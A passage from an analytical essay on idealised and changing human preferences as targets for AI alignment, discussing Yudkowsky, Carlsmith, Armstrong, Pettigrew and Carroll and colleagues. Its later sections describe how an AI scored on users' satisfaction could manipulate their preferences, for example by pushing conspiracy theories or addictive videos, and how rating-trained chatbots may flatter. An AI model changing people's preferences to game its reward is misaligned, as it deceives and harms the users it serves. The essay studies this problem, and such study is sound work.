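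David Lewis (1989) combined idealisation with higher-order preferences. He held that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that something is a value if we would value it after imagining it as fully as possible. He allowed that different people might end up valuing different things.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applied the idea to an AI acting for all of humanity. In one example, Fred wants a diamond and chooses box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box B Fred's "volition" because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act where these extrapolated wishes agree.

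Yudkowsky expected some predictions of what people would want to be much less trustworthy than others. A volition has "spread" if it could come out in several ways, and "muddle" if it contradicts itself, as when Fred would complain whether or not he got a banana. Its "distance" is how hard it would be to explain to the person as he is now. Yudkowsky thought the AI should give distant volitions more weight as reasons to prevent something than as reasons to bring it about. For example, if our remote future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, the AI should stop people from destroying existing cheesecake, but it shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake.

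### Being wrong about what you want

Idealising preferences, by asking what people would want if they knew more, is a good answer to the charge of emptiness. If Fred chooses box A because he wrongly believes it contains a diamond, and his preferences are just his choices, then he gets what he prefers by getting box A. But if his preferences are what he would want if he knew more, "I want box A" can be false, and an AI that then gives him box A has failed. We can also test a claim about what he would want by telling him where the diamond is and seeing whether he changes his mind.

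That test is easy because the informed Fred differs from the actual Fred by a single fact. When the ideal self is more remote, a defender can use it to explain away anything. He has already told a weeping Ana that the AI satisfied deeper preferences she doesn't know she has, and he can now add that she would agree if she were wiser. Yudkowsky saw this danger and wrote that, among human beings, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests.

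He allowed an AI to go further, because it might be able to look inside Fred's mind. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect other people. The AI finds that he really hates Steve, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to outgrow his hatred. If it predicts that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, it concludes that the murder is no part of Fred's volition. This is a claim about Fred that could be false. But the AI has chosen to consult a Fred without the hatred, and a Fred who kept the hatred but stopped believing that it never justifies killing would have given a different answer. Fred's own hopes favour the first version in this case, but people's hopes won't always be so clear.

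Yudkowsky also gives his own version of the absorption argument. He says that people who think one particular morality should govern everything have nothing to fear, because the AI extrapolates their moral thinking along with the rest of them. The result will include any argument that every open-minded person would accept. Yet he admits that most people might turn out selfish when extrapolated, and might vote to exclude the minority who care about fairness. So his proposal isn't empty, because he can describe how following its rule could produce a world he would hate.

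### Whether one person could judge every life

David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) doubted that anyone could be fully informed in the way these theories require. Suppose Ana wants to know whether she would be better off as a nun in a closed order or as a jazz singer. To compare the two lives, she would have to know what each is like from the inside. But for someone who entered the convent young, part of the experience may be knowing little about any other life. If Ana first spends ten years singing in clubs, she can't then experience the convent in that way.

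Sobel also considered having Ana forget each life before she starts the next, then recover all the memories at the end. But the Ana who remembers everything still has to judge the nun's contentment from a point of view the nun never had, and remembering how something felt isn't the same as feeling it. Rosati added that appreciating different lives may require different characters. Someone able to appreciate all of them might be so unlike Ana that Ana could fairly ask why that person's opinion should count as hers.

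Defenders can reasonably reply that ordinary decisions don't require an adviser who has lived every life. Lonnie-Plus, for example, only needs to know some physiology. An adviser might also learn, without living each life, how Ana would respond to it, as a doctor can understand an illness she has never had.

This works less well for whole ways of life. Suppose the adviser learns that Ana the nun and Ana the singer would each rate their lives at 9 out of 10. Each would be using a scale that her own life helped to form. To compare the ratings, the adviser needs a common scale for two people who share a childhood, which is much the same problem as comparing Ana with Ben. Idealisation therefore helps least with the choices between very different futures that an advanced AI might face.

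### Why listen to the ideal self?

Even if a fully informed Ana is possible, we still have to explain why her preferences matter more than the actual Ana's. David Enoch (2005) pointed out that we usually idealise judges to find a truth that doesn't depend on them. For example, we trust a person with a good watch about the time because the watch tracks the time. But if what is valuable for Ana depends on her attitudes, there is no independent truth for the fully informed Ana to track.

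The philosopher Dale Dorsey answers that subjectivism, the view that a person's good depends on her own attitudes, itself requires us to idealise those attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose. He thinks both sides have overlooked how much the purposes of idealisation differ. One purpose is fairly uncontroversial because information only corrects a person's choice of means, as it does for Fred, who already wants a diamond, and Lonnie, who already wants to feel better. It is much harder to see how information could settle what Ana should want in the first place.

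Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, develops this worry. He imagines Clippy, a robot with the goal "maximise paperclips" written in a particular part of its program. Its designers could make Clippy cleverer and check that the goal hadn't changed. Human values aren't written in one place like this. People have a tangle of desires, habits and principles, which idealisation has to turn into a set of values, so nobody can check the result against values that the person had all along.

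A mind with full information would be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself, "galaxy Joe", with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with tiny mirrors that compute something it can't explain to him. Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe tells him this would be a ridiculous mistake. He would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe, but people also come to agree with whoever has successfully brainwashed them.

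He also gives a more everyday example. A novel contains no falsehoods or bad logic, but it reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. The novel might show her a better way to live, or it might only corrupt her. She can know every fact about the novel and its effects and still not know which description to accept, so defining her ideal self as fully informed doesn't tell us whether that self has read it.

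Carlsmith still finds some use for idealisation. Almost none of the selves he might plausibly become wants to devote the world to eating bricks, so he can be confident that doing so would be a mistake. Where the selves disagree, he thinks he has to treat them as advisers and make up his own mind, which involves creating his values as well as discovering them. That is a natural view of a person, but it leaves an AI acting for Ana with nothing to discover on those matters until she has made up her mind.

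### Choosing how to reflect

The AI could help Ana make up her mind if it knew how she should go about it. It might show her the evidence, let her argue with friends, or have her live for a year in each kind of future. These processes could lead her to different conclusions, so someone has to choose among them. If that choice is based on her preferences, we need to know which ones.

A person's actual preferences may be a poor guide to how we should idealise her, because they may conflict or favour a process that would lock in an error. Her idealised preferences would be a better guide, but we can't identify them until we have chosen a way of idealising her. Carlsmith compares relying on them to telling people who can't agree on a voting procedure to choose one by voting with the best procedure.

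One way to avoid the circularity is to look for preferences that a person would keep after reflecting in the way she prefers. Let s stand for everything Ana prefers at some point, including how she prefers to reflect. Let P_s be the process of reflection she endorses in state s, and let P_s(s) be the state it would leave her in. Her preferences are stable if P_s(s) = s, which makes s a fixed point of P_s.

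Suppose Ana is thinking about whether machines should do all the work. She might be in any of these five states:

| State | Future she prefers | Process she endorses | State she ends up in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | People still work | Read the best critics of her view | 2 |
| 2 | Machines do everything | Change nothing | 2 |
| 3 | People still work | Change nothing | 3 |
| 4 | People still work | Spend a year without a job | 5 |
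| 5 | Machines do everything | Spend a year in a job she loves | 4 |

States 2 and 3 are stable, but they favour opposite futures. In states 4 and 5, Ana would change her mind every year for ever. She prefers the same future in states 1, 3 and 4, but only state 3 of these is stable. It is stable because she refuses to think any further, which has nothing to do with the merits of work. If she endorsed "change nothing" in every state, all five would be stable, and the test would rule none of them out.

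We could require the process to confront Ana with all the relevant evidence, which would rule out refusing to think. But in state 3 she doesn't want to look at it, so this requirement doesn't come from her preferences. We could instead require that her view recover from small disturbances, as the couple's happiness returns to 1 after a little bad news. No view passes this test if the process is "change nothing", since any disturbance remains. But a sect member's view would pass easily if the sect persuades every doubter to believe again.

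The best remedy is to start from Ana's actual state. If she is in state 1, the process she endorses takes her to state 2, where she stays, so her starting point determines the answer even though stability alone doesn't. This remedy assumes that she endorses one definite process. It also gives her preferences about reflection complete authority over everything else she cares about, and as Carlsmith notes, people don't treat them that way. If Ana learned that reading the critics would make her give up something she cherishes, she might decide to keep it and distrust the reading list.

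Adding supervision doesn't give the process a firm foundation either, because wherever the checking stops, the result might contain a mistake that further checking would have caught. Carlsmith imagines defining his values as whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, with ten more copies checking every step. He then asks why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another team to check the checkers.

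Yudkowsky wanted the AI to extrapolate people in the way they would want, and even to rewrite its own method if they would prefer a different one. But he accepted that it must begin with a method that already works reasonably well, since, as he put it, "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." He also accepted that different starting methods might lead to different final methods, each best by its own standard. This didn't trouble him much, provided that people ended up somewhere nice to live. That is a sensible attitude for an engineer, but it means that the programmers' choice of starting method may determine which of several futures people get, each approved by the method that produced it. It also means that he relies on an extra standard, "somewhere nice to live", to accept that result.

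### The same arguments in a different order

Ana's view can depend on how her reflection happens to go, even if she is willing to listen. Suppose her view sits on a scale from −5 (machines should do everything) to 5 (people should still work), and she starts at 0. She will hear one argument for work, that people need to feel needed, and one against, that most jobs are drudgery. An argument moves her 3 points toward its side if she is undecided or already leans that way, but only 1 point if she leans the other way.

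| Order | At the start | After one argument | After both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Being needed, then drudgery | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Drudgery, then being needed | 0 | −3 | −2 |

Going over the arguments again wouldn't make the two Anas agree. The one at 2 would move to 5 and then 4, and the one at −2 would move to −5 and then −4. Both have heard the same arguments, and each could endorse listening to both sides any number of times, but doing so would never reverse her verdict.

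A defender could say that Ana is biased, because the order of the arguments shouldn't affect where she ends up. If she gave each argument a fixed weight of 3, she would finish at 0 in either order. If she gave the argument about drudgery a weight of only 2, she would finish at 1 in either order. The defender is right about beliefs about ordinary facts. Probability theory implies that learning two pieces of evidence should leave you in the same place whichever you learn first, and where the diamond is doesn't depend on the order in which Fred hears the clues. But if Ana's reflection determines her values, the arguments aren't evidence of any further fact, so no weights are the correct ones. She might also learn from experiences rather than arguments. Raising a child may change how she reads a certain novel, and reading the novel may change how she raises a child, but she can't do both first.

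The AI could predict what she would think after hearing the arguments in every possible order, and check whether the results agree. Ten arguments can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. If Ana would oppose cruelty to animals after all of them, she and the AI have learned something important. If she would favour work after 60 per cent of them, it is less clear what they have learned. Yudkowsky would call this "spread", and he wanted the AI to leave such options open until people decide. That seems wise, but on these questions her idealised preferences don't determine which future the AI should bring about, and if the AI chose the order for her, it would be choosing her answer.

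There is an argument that Ana should trust reflection anyway, but it is much stronger if she has no firm view yet. On this argument, if all good processes lead to the same view, she gains by adopting it, and if they don't, she loses nothing, since no answer is better than another. But if she is already sure that cruelty is wrong, and some process would lead her to abandon that view only because of the order in which she read things, she would lose a great deal by her current standards.

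### Armstrong on trusting the person you want to be

A 2013 post by Stuart Armstrong about his own extrapolated volition gives an example of reflection going wrong. He begins by wanting to be more altruistic, so the next version of him cares more about other people. That version wants to be more altruistic still, and begins to care about animals. Later versions decide that the line between humans and animals is arbitrary, then the line around sentient creatures, and then, because of borderline cases such as viruses, the line between living and non-living things. Eventually one version values everything that exists. The last version is distressed that animals eat each other and damage rocks, so he decides to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects undisturbed.

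Each Armstrong chose to become the next one. The sequence would pass the test of stability as long as the last Armstrong was content to stay as he was. Armstrong concluded that you may trust the person you want to be to act well without trusting that person to choose whom to become. He didn't claim that his values would drift like this, but he wanted his initial values to prevail in any large conflict with later ones.

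He later developed a more cautious way to use people's preferences about their own preferences, which he calls meta-preferences. His 2019 research agenda starts from the comparisons people actually make in their heads and combines them into a utility function. Meta-preferences mainly raise or lower the weight of other preferences. For example, if Ana's spite towards a colleague has a weight of 4, and she wishes she weren't spiteful, the AI might reduce that weight to 1. The AI wouldn't have to imagine an Ana without spite, ask who that Ana wants to become, and keep repeating the process.

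This makes runaway reflection less likely, but somebody still has to decide how far a meta-preference may reduce the weight of another preference. Ana's spite and her wish to be rid of it are both desires, and Carlsmith asks why the second should take priority over the first just because it is about the first. We feel that it obviously should for Fred, who believes hatred never justifies killing, but we may feel the opposite about the woman whose parents taught her that dancing is sinful. Armstrong can accept this because he thinks we partly construct people's preferences, and he was looking for an adequate way to do so, not the uniquely correct one. But someone who adopts his method can't say that the AI is only discovering what Ana already wants.

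### Preferences that nobody has formed yet

Some people reply to the absorption argument that Ana doesn't yet have the preferences the AI is supposed to satisfy. She can say how she would like the far future to go, but she also thinks she should work out a more considered view, and until she does, there is nothing definite for the AI to find. Her reflection might be less like doing a calculation than like living her life, making new friends and reading new books over a long time. On this view, Ana should have authority over the process, and nobody may tell her that she "really" prefers something she would reject after reflecting in her own way.

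The AI might not save time by predicting the result. To know what Ana would think after a very long life, it might have to simulate that life in such detail that the simulated Ana mattered morally as much as the real one. Yudkowsky hoped to avoid this by making rough predictions about large groups. For instance, an AI might be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree to something, without modelling any of them closely. Such a prediction may be enough for urgent decisions about humanity as a whole, but the AI would learn little from it about Ana in particular. Yudkowsky also admitted that avoiding conscious simulations might bias the results.

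A defender of the absorption argument can reasonably reply that Ana already wants time to work out what she thinks, and would hate the AI to put the universe into an irreversible state before she has finished. An AI that served her present wants would therefore protect her reflection and give her time to finish it. Her present preferences don't need to settle the whole future, as long as they include preferences about how she will go on deciding about it.

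The rejoinder shows that the preference target can handle unformed preferences. But it changes the AI's job considerably, from bringing about the best future to looking after the conditions in which someone can think about which future is best. That person's preferences about those conditions may also be unformed, since few people have considered how they would like to spend a thousand years of reflection. And if Ben wants his present opinions made permanent, then by the same reasoning an AI that serves him should make them permanent.

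Ana will also want company. Once she and other people take part in each other's reflection, someone has to decide how their society should work in the meantime, including who holds power, how much of life still depends on human effort, and how to treat the animals they live with. The absorption argument was meant to make most of these questions unnecessary. They do become somewhat easier, because people who want a good setting for reflection don't have to agree on where it should end. But people have to start answering these questions before the AI can find out what everyone finally prefers.

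### Where "full information" gets its meaning

In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a person's preference ranking mixes their values with social pressure, impulse purchases, addictions and passing fads. Researchers try to filter these influences out by correcting for biases or, as some welfare economists do, by ignoring choices made under "ancillary conditions" such as addiction. But the ranking doesn't specify what counts as full information or which conditions are ancillary. According to Edelman and colleagues, researchers settle this with judgements about authenticity and human flourishing that come from outside the ranking.

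The same difficulty came up with Vera, who bought cigarettes and then threw them away. We can't decide which of those was her mistake without a view about what counts as a mistake, and adding her preferences about her own preferences to the ranking wouldn't give us one.

Edelman and colleagues add that even asking people about their preferences requires a theory of value. An interviewer has infinitely many comparisons to choose from. To find out whether Ana values integrity, the interviewer has to know that questions about keeping promises under pressure are relevant, and so has to know what integrity is. This second argument seems weaker to the extent that people can understand a value without sharing it. An anthropologist can ask excellent questions about family honour without thinking that it matters. Deciding that Vera's cravings don't count, however, requires a judgement about what matters.

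In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. They chose the papers by starting from four influential ones, three of which train models on human feedback, so the sample probably overstates the field's reliance on preferences. The finding still suggests that many researchers haven't addressed which preferences count as values.

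As an alternative, Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value". These would limit what can count as a value, much as a grammar limits what can count as a sentence without telling anyone what to say. A thick model would also record how someone's values support each other. It could represent that Ana cares about honesty because honesty makes trust possible, whereas a preference ranking shows only that she puts honest outcomes higher. If she asked an AI assistant for help with her health, the assistant might find out that she wants energy and joy, not just the longest possible life. One existing version treats a value as a policy about what to pay attention to when choosing. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

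In their separate paper on going beyond preferences, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues base the standards for an AI system on the job it does. A general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, and a system with a narrower task should meet the standards for that task. The people a system affects should negotiate and agree on these standards. Suppose an AI interprets between Ana and a hospital doctor, and the doctor would like it to soften a diagnosis. If the agreed standard for interpreters is to translate faithfully, the AI can follow it without working out Ana's and the doctor's utility functions or adding them together.

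This proposal suits hospitals better than it suits an AI capable of remaking the world, because people have no established idea of how to remake the world well. This limitation is partly deliberate, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want many AI systems with different roles and reject the aim of aligning one powerful system with the preferences of all humanity. But if somebody builds such a system anyway, the people negotiating its standards will have to settle much of what Ana and Ben disagreed about, including who gets to take part.

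### Counting the standards as preferences

A defender of the absorption argument will say that these standards are preferences too. If Ana thinks interpreters should be faithful, she prefers futures in which they are, and if she thinks people should reflect with full information, she has a preference about reflection. The critics also seem to need something like preferences. Edelman and colleagues want to separate passing fads from what most people would recognise as legitimate values, which sounds like an appeal to what people accept. In a society that admired blood feuds, most people might recognise revenge as a legitimate value.

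Yudkowsky made a similar point to a correspondent who worried that his proposal would put inalienable rights to a vote. He answered that if a right holds whatever anyone thinks of it, an AI can learn about it only from people who believe in it, because nothing else in the world records it. He seems correct about where the AI would get its evidence. But the belief that torture is wrong whatever anyone thinks is not a belief about what anyone thinks. Yudkowsky expected that people would afterwards say those rights should never have depended on a majority, and that the AI's successor might have a bill of rights built in.

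So the defender can count the standards as preferences, but one problem is that a standard then applies only to people who hold it. Suppose Ben tells his AI never to let him hear a criticism of his views. If full information matters only because people prefer it, and Ben doesn't, the AI should obey. The defender answered the charge of emptiness by saying that someone like Ben is wrong about what he wants if hearing the criticisms would change his mind. He can no longer say this without holding Ben to a standard that Ben's preferences don't contain.

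Another problem is that a standard which becomes a preference has to compete with other preferences. Suppose Ana's wish for a faithful translation has a strength of 5 and the doctor's wish for a gentle one has a strength of 6. If the AI adds them up, it softens the diagnosis. But the standard for interpreters was meant to keep the doctor's wish from affecting the translation, however strong that wish is. The defender could give the standard so much weight that it always wins, or let it decide which wishes count before the AI adds anything up. Either would give the right result, but only because he had already decided that faithful translation should work as a rule, which doesn't follow from the strengths of the two wishes.

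Ana also runs into a problem if she takes the absorption argument as advice about how to think. She can't decide which standards to accept by asking what she would prefer after ideal reflection, because the reflecting Ana would also have to decide, by thinking about honesty, work and animals. If the reflecting Ana also asked only what an ideal Ana would prefer, neither of them would ever think about those subjects. For this reason, Yudkowsky wanted people to go on inventing their own philosophies. He warned that otherwise we might one day consult our extrapolated volitions and get only the answer "The only answering procedure you know is asking your volition."

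## Preferences that the AI can change

An AI that keeps Ana company while she works out what she wants will also affect what she comes to want. The preference target only requires that the world and Ana's preferences match, so an AI can meet it by changing either one.

Suppose Ana values an evening of reading at 6 and an evening of scrolling through videos at 2. Her AI could find her good books, or it could spend a year recommending more and more gripping videos, after which she would value reading at 1 and scrolling at 10.

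| What happens | Value by her preferences today | Value by her preferences in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI leaves her tastes alone, and she reads | 6 | 6 |
| The AI changes her tastes, and she scrolls | 2 | 10 |

The influence succeeds by her later preferences (10 against 6) but fails by her present ones (2 against 6). If designers score the AI on how satisfied Ana is in a year, it does best by changing her preferences, and she will then agree that her evenings have improved. An AI scored this way could succeed by making people content with what they would have got anyway, wherever they are easier to change than the world is.

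The obvious remedy is to count only present preferences, but this rules out some changes that people would later value. Suppose Vera has no interest in opera. She values her usual evenings at 3, and a winter of lessons followed by nights at the opera at −1. The rule therefore forbids the lessons, even though after them she would love opera and value the same winter and nights at 5. A rule that counts only later preferences would allow the lessons, but it would also have the AI turn Ana into a scroller.

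### Adding preference change to the model

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem formally. In the usual model of an AI that learns by trial and error, the AI's actions change the state of the world, and one fixed reward function scores each step. The paper adds the person's "cognitive state", meaning anything that affects how she evaluates a step, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change which state she is in. The same step can therefore have several scores, and the model leaves open which one counts.

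In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially scores doing nothing at 10 and seeing conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a believer, who scores doing nothing at −100 and seeing more conspiracy theories at 100. Suppose the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at each moment. Over two steps, doing nothing earns 20 and showing him the theories earns 0 (−100 + 100). Over three steps, doing nothing earns 30 and showing him the theories earns 100, so an AI that plans three or more steps ahead will convert him.

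They also prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person can change only once. If her long-run average score could be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will change her, because the loss from changing her happens once and the gain recurs. Ana gains 4 every evening, so even if the year of influence lowered her total score by 400, she would make up the loss after 100 evenings.

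Carroll and colleagues then use the same numbers in a second example. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Many people who object to converting Bob would be happy for the trainer to nudge Diana, but no formula that uses only the numbers can treat the two cases differently. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because the model leaves out details such as how the AI changes each person. But they think it would be very hard to include everything relevant, and if the AI's methods were included, somebody would have to judge which ones are acceptable.

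### Eight targets

Carroll and colleagues compare eight targets that an AI might aim at when preferences can change, and find a fault in each.

| Target | How it judges what the AI does | Fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | Each step by the person's preferences at that step | Often rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Everything by her preferences at the end | Ignores her earlier objections, so even one step is enough to make converting Bob worthwhile |
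| Initial reward | Everything by her preferences at the start | Can lock her in, or make her miserable later |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences she would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping her improve on those preferences, and can still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | As for real-time reward, but her preferences must develop as they would have without the AI | May permit little except inaction |
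| Myopic reward | Only the next step, by her current preferences | Makes the AI less capable, and can still reward influence |
| Privileged reward | Everything by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | No set of preferences she could come to have may rank the result below inaction | May permit nothing except inaction |

An AI that goes by a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. The AI encourages him, and once he lives as a poet he hates it, scoring −10 at every step. Helping Derek pursue his ambition has made him lose it, but the AI will go on encouraging him because it still goes by what he wanted at the start.

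Making the AI plan less far ahead protects Bob but not people who read clickbait. A misleading headline attracts a click today and makes users distrust the site later, so an AI that plans only one step ahead keeps showing such headlines. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait.

They devised ParetoUD themselves. It also rules out a policy that passes its test if another passing policy is better according to some set of preferences and worse according to none. It protects Ana's reading, but it forbids nudging Diana and teaching Vera about opera, because both women currently prefer to be left alone. *Constructive Alignment* objects that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction much of the time. The objection seems right for education, but not for ordinary services. Ana wants the AI to mend her boiler whether she spends her evenings reading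 or scrolling, so ParetoUD permits the repair and rules out doing nothing.

People who design "nudges", which steer choices without forbidding any, have faced the same problem. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) examines the criterion that a nudge should leave people better off by their own judgment. The criterion works well when people already have clear preferences or want help with self-control. But when a nudge produces the preferences by which people later judge it, the criterion may not give a single answer. Carroll and colleagues report that the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed that people should approve of a nudge both before and after it, and they regard ParetoUD's test as a generalisation of his idea.

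They also argue that, under simplifying assumptions, current training methods resemble some of the targets in the table. Recommender systems that learn over time from clicks resemble real-time reward. Training a chatbot on human ratings resembles final reward, because people rate a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

### How much AI systems already change people

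These arguments concern what an AI would gain by changing people. The evidence that AI systems actually do so is more limited. *Constructive Alignment* cites an experiment in which Facebook altered what 689,003 users saw and the emotions they expressed shifted. In another experiment, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. More recent research found that generative AI improved individuals' creative work but made different people's work more alike. So software can change what people feel, think and make, but none of these findings shows that a system learned to change its users because this made them easier to please.

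Other researchers worry that an AI will keep serving people's old preferences. *Static vs Dynamic Alignment* argues that training will most likely produce an AI that serves what people wanted during training, although one that kept up with what they want now would be better. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the worry to a whole population, arguing that AI systems that tie people strongly to their past preferences will fit a changing society less and less well, and that flattery may hide the problem. An AI that keeps up with Ana's preferences is better for her if she changes her mind by herself, but if the AI changed her mind, keeping up lets it count her scrolling as a success.

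*Constructive Alignment* proposes limits on how an AI may change a person while it pursues her well-being. One limit is that she must not be too dissatisfied when she looks back with the preferences she ends up with. Ana the contented scroller would meet this limit. Another limits the conflict between her urges, goals, identity and values. This is meant to lead the AI to help her act on her deeper commitments, but the formula measures only disagreement, so an AI could also comply by weakening Ana's sense of herself as a reader. The proposal therefore relies heavily on a further aim, protecting people from manipulation, and somebody has to decide what counts as manipulation.

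### Preferences about how to change

A defender of the absorption argument can reply that Ana already has preferences about how her preferences may change, and that the AI should follow those. The defender gave the same answer to people who want human values to keep developing. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes a man called Giang who values seriousness in everything but would like to value frivolity a little more. If he spends more time with his friend Gail, his preferences will gradually come to match hers. An AI that served Giang's present preferences could suggest that he call Gail.

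The same may be true of Vera. Suppose she values the lessons and the opera at −1 but also values having broader tastes at 5. The total is 4, more than the 3 she assigns to her usual evenings, so the AI may offer her the lessons without appealing to any preference she would form later. But if Ana would hate to lose her love of books, the AI must not change her tastes.

This reply is right about a gap in Carroll and colleagues' model, which cannot directly represent a preference about changing from one set of preferences to another. They list this as a limitation and think adding such preferences might help capture which kinds of influence are legitimate. Bob's and Diana's cases would then no longer look identical in the model if Bob dreads becoming a believer and Diana, even when tired, wishes she exercised.

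But some people have no preferences of this kind. A four-year-old has no view about which tastes she should grow up to have, yet any AI that teaches her will affect them. If the AI treats her silence as a refusal, it can't teach her anything, but if it treats her silence as consent, it can teach her to love whatever is easiest to provide. The AI can ask an adult, but *Constructive Alignment* notes that people often work out their preferences while answering, so the wording of the question can change the answer, as it did in Tversky and Kahneman's question about the disease. If Vera has never thought about opera, asking her about it may give her a preference she didn't have before.

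Some people have conflicting preferences about how their own views change. Suppose Leo wants to follow good arguments wherever they lead and also wants to keep his religious faith. If his AI knows an argument that would probably end his faith, it can't respect both wishes. The defender can say that the AI should follow the stronger wish if there is one, but Leo may never have compared them.

Ana might also approve of each week's change in her tastes but object to the total. Over the year, scrolling gains about 0.15 a week and reading loses about 0.1. The defender can tell the AI to measure the total change, but then he has to choose a starting point. If the AI resets the starting point every Monday, it will never find a large change, but if it measures from Ana's twentieth birthday, it may resist changes that are a normal part of growing older.

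An AI could also start by changing a person's preferences about being changed. Suppose it spends January persuading Ana that only dull people cling to their old tastes. From February she welcomes being changed, and the AI has her permission for everything it does afterwards. The defender can reply that the persuasion was itself a change, which Ana's preferences in December forbade. That is a good reply if those preferences were her own.

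But parents, advertisers and other software have influenced people before they meet an AI. Suppose a sect has taught Ben never to want to hear anything that might weaken his loyalty. An AI that follows his preferences about change will preserve the sect's influence on him. The same problem arises once Bob believes conspiracy theories, because he then wants the AI to show them to him even if he stops believing them. As Carroll and colleagues point out, an AI that took the believer's preferences as its starting point would convert him again if he recovered by chance.

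The defender could exclude preferences that result from manipulation. A natural test is whether the influence would still work if the person knew exactly how it worked. Vera can understand everything her teacher is doing and still come to love opera, whereas Ana might stop watching if she learned that the AI had chosen the videos to make books seem dull. The test isn't perfect, since some gamblers know how slot machines keep people playing and play anyway. And like the standard of full information, the test doesn't come from Ben's preferences, because he is grateful to the sect.

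### Weighing past, present and future selves

An AI could give some weight to what a person wants at different times instead of choosing one moment's preferences, but it would have to decide whether preferences she has given up still count. Parfit described wanting to be a poet when he was young and later losing the desire. If an AI counted every year of wanting something equally, 30 years of wanting to be a poet at a strength of 5 would outweigh 2 years of wanting not to be one at a strength of 10 (150 against 20). The AI should then push the older man to write poems, which most people find absurd.

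Parfit noticed that many desires are conditional on their own persistence. Someone who plans to swim this afternoon, for example, usually wants to do so only if she still feels like it then. But Parfit thought the young man's ambition to write poems need not depend on his still caring about poetry, so this kind of conditionality doesn't explain why we should ignore the ambition.

Pettigrew thinks we shouldn't always ignore past values. He imagines Roshni, whose late grandmother made sacrifices for her education and wanted her to go to university. It seems reasonable for Roshni to give her grandmother's wish some weight. Blandine spent years preparing to be a musician and has just lost all interest in it. Her earlier self gave up time with friends to practise and study, and that work has earned her a place to study physics. Pettigrew argues that a person who has justly benefited from certain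 sacrifices by her past selves owes their preferences some weight.

But Roshni's grandmother still had her wish when she died, whereas Blandine gave hers up. Pettigrew answers by treating Blandine as a group of selves at different times, so that her earlier self never changed its mind but ceased to exist. Someone who sees her as one person who has learned what matters to her will find this less convincing. Pettigrew grants that the cases would differ if values were beliefs about what is objectively good, because Blandine's present beliefs would already take account of what she knew before.

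Pettigrew applies the same picture to the future. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he describes spending a long time deciding whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change his values. He proposes that a person in this position should act as a collective of her different selves by taking a weighted average of their utilities. The table applies this to Ana and Vera. Ana's alternative is reading, which is worth 6 to her at both times, and Vera's is her usual evenings, which are worth 3.

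| Weight on present self | Weight on later self | Changing Ana into a scroller | Teaching Vera to love opera |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 8 | 3.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 5 |

With these numbers, any weights that make the opera lessons worthwhile also make changing Ana worthwhile. Other numbers could reverse this, but with fixed weights the result depends only on the size of the numbers, not on how the AI brought about the change.

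Each choice of weights also assumes something. Putting all the weight on Ana's present self assumes that a preference has authority just because she holds it now. Putting it all on her later self assumes that her approval of a choice counts even when the choice produced that approval. Pettigrew's case of Deborah, which involves no manipulation, makes this second assumption hard to believe. If Deborah conceives now, while she has a virus, her child will probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. If she conceived now, she would come to love that particular child and prefer having had him to any other, but this hardly seems a reason not to wait. Equal weights assume that selves count equally and that we can compare the strength of Ana's love of reading today with that of her love of scrolling next year, which is much like comparing the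 strength of Ana's preferences with that of Ben's.

Parfit suggested that it can be reasonable to care less about a future self who is less closely connected to you in memory, character and aims. In one of his cases, a young Russian nobleman expects to inherit land and lose his socialist ideals. He signs a document that gives the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later asks her to, because he regards a man without those ideals as somebody else.

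This approach can distinguish Ana from Vera. If Ana's later self, the scroller, is so unlike her that the later self gets a weight of only 0.3, changing Ana is worth 4.4 (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10), less than 6. If opera leaves Vera mostly as she was and her later self gets 0.75, the lessons are worth 3.5 and the AI may offer them. But the approach assumes that the more a change alters someone, the less her later approval matters. Ben would change more by leaving his sect than Ana would by giving up books, so his later relief would count for very little.

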